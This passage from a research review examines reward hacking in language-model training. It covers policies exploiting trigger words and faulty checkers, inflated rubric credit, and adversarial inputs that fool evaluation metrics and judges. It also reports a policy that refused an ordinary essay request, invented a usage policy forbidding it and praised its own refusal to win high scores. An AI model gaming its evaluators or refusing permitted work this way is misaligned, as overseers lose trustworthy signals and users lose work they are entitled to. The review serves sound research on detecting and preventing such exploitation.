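Here *A*(*y*) is how far the response's reward lies above or below its group's average, in standard deviations, when the exact checker assigns the rewards. *C* is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be more accurate than others. They trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. These are four of the runs:

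| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last phrase came from the prompt, and the model began repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage but was rarer, and it disappeared before the policy could exploit it. A policy can't exploit a trigger it never produces. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and it trained as well as with the exact checker.

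A trigger that works only some of the time is also harder to exploit. When the checker accepted responses with "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word, and training was nearly normal. At that rate, responses with "python" would still have been rewarded more often at first than ordinary solutions, so the policy presumably learned to solve more than half of the sums before it had produced the word often enough for training to reinforce it.

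### Why *J* is a poor guide

A checker that accepts any response containing "python" has a *J* close to 1 if the policy rarely writes the word, so a test before training would rate it as nearly perfect. A low *J* can also be misleading. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected every answer in English and so had a false-negative rate near 1 and a *J* near 0. The error model predicts almost no learning in this case, but both policies recovered after a delay. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to make errors.

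Removing some of a checker's errors can make the outcome worse. The checker that accepted nearly correct answers let them be slightly too high or too low. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer false positives at the start, but the policies ended up less accurate, apparently because training now pushed their answers in that direction.

*J* can also change because the responses change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Nobody has measured this directly during training, but a policy's mistakes may well become harder to detect as it improves.

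These experiments used hand-made errors on one arithmetic task. The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse was the same with three training algorithms, three random seeds and a model with 32 billion parameters. It was less regular for the instruction-tuned model, which collapsed in most of the runs that rewarded nearly correct answers.

Using an exact checker on one training step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every output and provided no training signal, so all the learning came from the exact checker. This remedy requires an exact checker, and a developer who has one would need a reason, such as cost, not to use it on every step.

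### Collapse against ordinary judges

Collapse also happens without a planted error. The training run that led Zhao and colleagues to their work on empty answers used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of them became one opening phrase.

Whether a policy finds such a weakness depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that the same training against another judge collapsed in five of ten runs within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. The other five runs presumably produced too few empty responses early on for training to reinforce them.

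Some naturally occurring errors are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) contrasts the errors that Egashira and colleagues added with those already in an existing test suite. Gupta and Joshi found that faulty unit tests for MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps. A gap in the tests for one exercise rewards a particular wrong program that doesn't help on the next exercise, whereas an opening phrase can work on every question.

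### Rubric rewards

Medical advice and explanations of science rarely have a single correct answer to check. A common alternative is to give the verifier a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for one prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the following reward:

*R* = (Σ₊ *w*ₖ · *g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ| · (1 − *g*ₖ)) / Σ |*w*ₖ|

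Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe what the response should do, and the second covers those with negative weights, which describe what it should avoid.

Suppose someone asks about a headache that has lasted a week. The rubric gives 5 points for listing warning signs, 3 for stating a safe daily dose of paracetamol, and −2 for recommending antibiotics. A response that lists the warning signs, omits the dose and doesn't mention antibiotics gets (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the verifier wrongly credits the dose, the response gets 1.0.

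Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On medical answers written before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

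Every 25 steps, they looked at which criteria the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ *w* · *N* · *U* / Σ *w* · *N*

*N* is 1 if the verifier newly credits a criterion, and *U* is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as rejected, so the rate is probably too low.

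| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The exploitation rate may have risen partly because genuine improvements became rarer, so that wrong credits made up a larger share of new credits. But the policy did get worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Larger policies had the same problem. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

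### Three ways to earn credit wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three types:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a time limit, and the response gives only the dose |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to see a doctor, and the response only lists warning signs |
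| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a warning about liver damage, and the response mentions side effects in general |

(The examples are invented.) The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. This suggests that the policy produced more and more text that was close enough to a criterion to pass, rather than discovering one trick, as happened in the collapsed runs.

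Checking every response with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses to each question, and compared how probable the policy found those responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability without rubric − log-probability with rubric)

The log-probabilities are per token. The gap is usually negative and approaches 0 as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric as it would with it. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to 0 within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But each setting had only one training run.

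### Better rubric scores and worse answers

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking the panel to compare the original model with the medical policy trained from it using the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

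The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Judges often favour long answers, so length bias can't easily explain why the panel preferred the shorter originals.

The makeup of the rubrics probably explains this. In a sample of 500, criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the judge to check correctness or the absence of something had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than anticipating every way in which it could be wrong, irrelevant or too long.

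This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not try changing the weights. They also did not have people compare the answers, although the panel's verdicts on single criteria agreed with medical and science experts' verdicts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

### How quickly a policy finds a bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias to an ordinary rubric score:

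reward = ordinary score + 0.5 · bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions. Because they recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see when it diverged from the total reward.

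The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, beginning between step 68 and step 478. The two exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following run and the fixed format in the health run. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them in the time available.

They also measured how strongly each feature went with success during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation:

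odds ratio = odds of the feature in good responses / odds of the feature in bad responses

In the instruction-following runs, exploitation began at step 116 for particular words (odds ratio 1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). A feature common in good responses spreads along with them, so the policy has more chances to receive the bonus. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that rare triggers spread only if they occur with correct answers.

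After its discovery, a bias seems to spread faster the more easily the model can produce the feature. Exploitation of the format grew most slowly, and Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Exploitation also made the policy worse at other tasks. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus, but only 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. Scores on Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge, hardly changed for some of the damaged models, perhaps because that judge shares the bias. The experiment is limited because the bonus was artificial, each run had only one, and the ordinary score also came from a model. But because the point at which exploitation began is known, the runs can be used to test methods for detecting it. Gupta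 and Joshi report that an auditing agent, which read the training logs without knowing the judge's bias, flagged all six exploited runs.

### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, but always keeping at least three. All responses to a prompt in the same step are scored on the same criteria, so none can score higher merely because its criteria were easier. On average, the method does not change the direction of learning, but it adds noise, most of all to responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

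They trained Qwen3 models for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent judge. Without dropout, the medical score of the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 according to the independent judge and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it rose to 72%. Gao and colleagues charted the same rise and fall for reward models. The table gives the independent judge's average score over the last 200 steps:

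| Model size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout gains up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science without requiring more judging, but it only slows the decline. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria left out. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have kept the score at 67.5, ten points above dropout's late average. Dropout therefore seems most useful when a developer can't afford a better judge to find the peak.

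Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and it further improved the independent judge's score at the same dropout rate.

### Rubric repair

Dropout can't penalise an error that no criterion mentions. To find such gaps before training begins, Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* generates bad responses that meet every criterion. In one example, the rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that does so but places the city in Asia gets full marks. In each round, a separate judge confirms the flaw before another model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model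 approves the change. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

Each criterion must also cover a single requirement. This should help with the partial satisfaction that Mahmoud and colleagues found, since a verifier can't then give credit for meeting only some of a criterion's requirements.

A verifier using the repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. The average for repaired rubrics fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to make them bad.

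Yang and colleagues then used rubrics for 2,000 prompts to train three small models. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. This is only indirect evidence that the repaired rubrics prevent exploitation, because the researchers did not track exploitation during training and used GPT-4.1 to judge the final responses. The method also relies on models to confirm the flaws, so a judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

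### Reasoning judges that move the problem

A judge that reasons before scoring is harder to fool in one sense. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold judge, the stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, either directly or after imitating its written reasoning. They then trained three policies against each small judge.

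Judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on ordinary responses. On a scale where 100 is perfect, agreement was 87.8 for a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning and 85.9 for a 4-billion-parameter judge with it. The two kinds behaved very differently in training. Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually earned high rewards from that judge while its scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent the exploitation.

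Policies trained against the reasoning judges also scored highly with the gold judge, but much of the improvement came suddenly, after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues found the cause by reading the responses of the policy built on Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, for example, it refused, invented a usage policy that forbade exactly that request, marked the response as finished, and added a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to warn against this pattern, but the judge still gave such responses high scores.

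The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the experiment. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to the baseline system's 89.6% of the time. That placed a small model above Gemini 2.5, which scored 85.2%. On the hard-prompts section, the policy scored 39.1%. The other two policies scored lower on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

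Policies trained against judges that learned to reason without imitating the gold judge's reasoning fooled only the training judge. Judges that did imitate it may therefore have copied its weaknesses too, so a trick learned against the training judge also worked on the gold judge. This is a problem for any experiment that uses a stronger model to check for exploitation, including those on rubrics and dropout, although a panel of judges from several companies should be harder to fool than one judge. In this case, a person could have discovered the problem with little effort, because the policy used the same strategy in all 100 responses that Liu and colleagues inspected.

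## Testing measures for robustness and combining them

Training a policy against a measure can expose flaws that nobody expected, but it is an expensive way to find them. Automated search for adversarial inputs costs less because it changes a text instead of a model. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, such as programs that label film reviews as positive or negative. TextFooler, a widely used search program, works roughly as follows:

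1. It ranks the words of a text by how much they affect the classifier's output.
2. Starting with the most important word, it tries replacements that have similar embeddings and the same part of speech.
3. It discards any version whose sentence embedding is too far from the original's.
4. It stops when the classifier's output changes.

BERT-Attack is similar but takes its replacements from BERT's predictions.

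### Why people have to check the results

The limit on sentence embeddings should ensure that the correct label stays the same. This often works for classifiers but not for quality measures. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of replacing "movie" with "dish" in "That's my favorite movie". The sentence is still positive, so a sentiment classifier that changes its label has made an error. But if the conversation was about films, the new sentence is a bad reply, and a quality measure should lower its score.

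A stricter limit on changes in meaning doesn't remove the problem. Huang and Baldwin (2023) point out in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* that a model that checks whether two sentences mean the same thing does much the same job as the measure under test. If the model detects no change in meaning but the measure's score drops, either could be wrong, and a person has to judge which.

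*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) tested how often adversarial attacks fool quality measures. The study took 440 German–English translations that scored in the top third on every measure tested, and used three search programs to try to push the scores into the bottom third. TextFooler and BERT-Attack succeeded most often against supervised measures, less often against embedding measures such as BERTScore, and least often against word-overlap measures. A version of TextFooler with stricter limits on changes to meaning and grammar rarely succeeded. Its highest success rate was 22%, against the supervised measure TransQuest.

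Three of the researchers read 240 of the successful attacks and judged that only about 9% preserved the translation's adequacy. One of these changed "says" to "states". A more typical attack turned "practiced several hours a day" into "practiced several calendar a dag", which deserves a low score. The success rates may therefore reflect how sensitive each measure is to damage more than how often it is wrong. The 9% is only a rough estimate for all the attacks, because the sample came from the tenth most similar to the original translations and the tenth least similar.

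### Scores that fall too far

Huang and Baldwin did not limit how much the meaning could change, and compared the measures with human judgments. They started from 19,000 German–English translations from WMT in 2012, 2017 and 2022, and used four search programs that replace, insert or delete words or characters. The programs found 102,176 altered versions that lowered BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET by more than one standard deviation without raising GPT-2 perplexity by more than 10.

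People then rated 2,800 of these versions and the translations they came from. In one case, "a large pot" had become "a large casserole", and COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations while the human rating fell by 0.95. In 25 of the 36 combinations of measure, year and search program, the measure's scores fell significantly further than the human ratings.

This shows that over-penalised translations are easy to find, but not that the measures over-penalise damage in general. The search kept only cases where a measure's score fell sharply, so even a measure with purely random errors would look too harsh on them. The search also did not cover bad edits that raise a score.

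Huang and Baldwin also devised a test for BERTScore that needs no human ratings. BERTScore can compare any two sentences, so it can score an edited translation against the original translation as well as against the reference. If the edited and original translations score as nearly identical, their scores against the reference should also be similar. An edit counted as a violation if it lowered the similarity to the original by no more than 0.3 standard deviations but lowered the score against the reference by more than 0.4. The search found violations for at most 5.8% of sentences.

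### AdvEval

Chen and colleagues wanted to find errors in both directions, including good texts with low scores, which word replacement seldom produces. In their program, AdvEval, one language model writes complete new candidates and another, the gold evaluator, stands in for human judgement. Each candidate gets a feedback score:

Good text scored low: feedback = α · gold score − measure's score

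Bad text scored high: feedback = measure's score − α · gold score

The constant α sets how much the gold score counts. The program repeatedly shows the writer its ten best attempts so far, with their feedback scores, and prompts it for a better one. The program needs only the measure's scores, not its parameters.

In one conversation, a diner asks whether a fish dish is good. AdvEval wrote a good reply meant to get too low a score from the measure, "You'll never eat better", and a bad reply meant to get too high a score, "I have never had it". TextFooler's attempt at a good reply was "Sure, it's a most popular flat".

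Chen and colleagues tested 12 measures on 11 datasets, with 100 items from each. These are the average success rates, according to the gold evaluator:

| Task | Good text scored low | Bad text scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 87% | 92% |
| Summaries | 85% | 59% |
| Questions about a passage | 61% | 93% |

The two columns cover different measures because Chen and colleagues tested only reference-free measures for overrating bad text. Among the measures that use a reference, BLEU underrated a good text in every case.

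The gold evaluator was PaLM 2 or GPT-4, and it makes mistakes too. Three people checked 780 texts from AdvEval, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The gold evaluator agreed with their majority on 72% to 78% of AdvEval's texts, depending on the task, and on 78% to 99% of the others. One likely reason is that exploiting an error of the gold evaluator raises AdvEval's feedback score just as much as exploiting an error of the measure. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, a success rate of 92% means about 69% real successes. That is still high, and TextFooler did much worse, since people judged 65% of its supposedly good texts to be bad.

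### When a second measure helps

If every measure has weaknesses, an obvious response is to combine several. Suppose two measures each accept 20% of bad texts and reject 10% of good ones, and a text must pass both. If their errors are independent, only 4% of bad texts get through, but 19% of good ones fail. If both measures accept the same bad texts, 20% of bad texts still get through.

A second measure is therefore most useful if it computes something different from the first. For example, ROUGE can catch self-praise that inflates a language model's rating, and an entailment check can catch a wrong number that BERTScore misses. Checkers for mathematics also make different errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but they miss 7% to 14% of the correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. Language-model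 verifiers accept wrong answers more often.

How to combine two such checkers depends on which error matters more. The table uses the error rates that Gupta and Joshi cite for MATH-500 and assumes that the two checkers reject correct answers independently:

| Accept an answer if | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The rule-based checker accepts it | 0% | 10.4% |
| The language model accepts it | 33.6% | 16.2% |
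| Both accept it | 0% | 24.9% |
| Either accepts it | 33.6% | 1.7% |

Accepting an answer that passes either check keeps most correct answers from being rejected, but a policy in training could then exploit every weakness of the language model. A developer could instead have people examine the answers the checks disagree on. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, most such answers were wrong.

### Nine judges and two votes

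Many developers combine several language-model judges by majority vote. The estimate that nine leading judges are worth about two independent ones comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. It rests on a standard formula from survey statistics. If the errors of *k* judges each have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average error has variance

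σ² · (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

With *n* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 items, and the correct label for each was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

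Kohli repeated the test on two more inference datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The last column is a simulation of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors:

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
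| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Many of the items are ambiguous even to people, which could explain some of the shared errors, but the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Replacing the panel with its best judge isn't easy, because a developer needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best.

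Varying the prompt or the company made little difference. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the panel at about 2.2 votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Correlations averaged about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy and estimating the judges' error rates from the votes. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one.

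Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, along with three Gemini models and five small open-weight models:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% |
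| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All 11 models | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Wrong labels may explain part of the overlap, because accurate judges would all appear to make the same error on a mislabelled pair. Flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the open-weight models, but those models make many more errors of their own.

The table also shows that a panel with more effective votes isn't always more accurate. Adding weaker judges to GPT, Claude and Grok made the panel more independent but less accurate. On a second dataset, where those three averaged only 71%, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

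Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look statistically significant when it isn't. Suppose ten judges each compare the systems on 100 prompts. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent overstates the evidence, because the ten votes on each prompt are correlated. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, this gave a *z* of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, while treating each prompt as one observation gave 1.52. The difference was significant only when votes were treated as independent in 28% of samples from one category of RewardBench, but in at most 2% of samples from two others.

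### CARE: modelling what the judges share

Averaging removes errors that are particular to one judge but keeps those that all judges share. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate shared errors from quality without labelled examples. In a simple version of their model, judge *j* gives a text the score

*s*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ · *Q* + *b*ⱼ · *C* + individual error

where *Q* is the text's quality and *C* is a confounder, something other than quality that influences several judges, such as length. The weights *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ show how strongly each judge responds to the two.

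CARE estimates these weights from how the judges' scores vary together. It separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many judges. By default, it treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it. If all the judges responded more strongly to length than to quality, CARE would presumably treat length as quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a risk.

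The tests of CARE used 12 datasets and 11 to 20 judges, all with at most 14 billion parameters. The largest improvement was on one dataset, where CARE's error was 26.8% lower than that of majority voting but only about 8% lower than that of the best existing method. On five of six datasets with yes-or-no or pairwise verdicts, the version of CARE designed for such verdicts was more accurate than every existing method.

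CARE and majority voting were also tested on some of the worthless responses from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Majority voting accepted 44% of responses containing only one punctuation mark and 67% of those containing only "Thought process:", while CARE accepted none of either. CARE accepted 37% to 50% of each of the other four kinds, compared with 56% to 64% for majority voting. Those rates are far too high for a training reward, and training a judge on truncated answers worked much better. The test contained only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether CARE rejects more correct answers than majority voting does.

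Kohli argues that methods like CARE can't overcome the lack of independent votes, but did not test it. The two sets of results are compatible. CARE's judges were small models, whose quality probably varies more, so weighting them can help more than weighting nine strong judges that fail on the same items. CARE can also include other kinds of judges. On one dataset, Zhao, Shin and colleagues added eight short programs, chosen with the help of labelled examples, that check properties such as structure and readability. CARE's error was then 15.2% lower than majority voting's.

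### What a robustness report should state

A claim that a measure is robust means little unless it specifies the kind of attack. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned PoE-Large, a dialogue measure, on about 3,600 adversarial examples from each of two attacks, TextFooler and AdvEval. On one dataset, TextFooler's success rate at making the measure underrate good replies fell from 52% to 9%, but AdvEval's fell only from 95% to 93%. Robustness also depends on the attacker's effort. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in which a known-incorrect program passed the tests on 18.4% of tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts.

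A report on a measure's robustness should give separate figures for good text scored low and bad text scored high. AdvEval got one judge, built on Baichuan 13B, to underrate good questions in only 14% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset, but to overrate bad ones in 98% to 100%. Averaging the two figures would hide how often this judge can be made to overrate bad text. Error rates can vary as much with the difficulty of the problem as with the type of error. One verifier that Gupta and Joshi describe rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter.

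For a language-model judge, readers need the exact model version, the full prompt and the settings. The prompt matters because a longer one can make the same model a much less accurate judge, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Al Masoud and colleagues also count output processing, such as extracting a score or combining several runs, as part of the judge. Readers need the same detail about rule-based checkers. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers.

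The human check should cover a random sample of the successful attacks, and the report should state how many people judged each text and how often they agreed. If a search reports success on 80% of texts and people confirm 60 of 100 randomly chosen successes, a better estimate of the success rate is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

Finally, the report should state how much computation the attack and the defence required. AdvEval could query a measure up to 300 times for each text, and its gold evaluator rated every candidate eight times. For panels of judges, Kohli recommends reporting the effective number of votes and treating results with caution if it is less than half the number of judges. All the nine-judge panels in Kohli's tests fell below that threshold, and increasing the number of judges from five to nine raised the effective number of votes only from 1.96 to 2.18.
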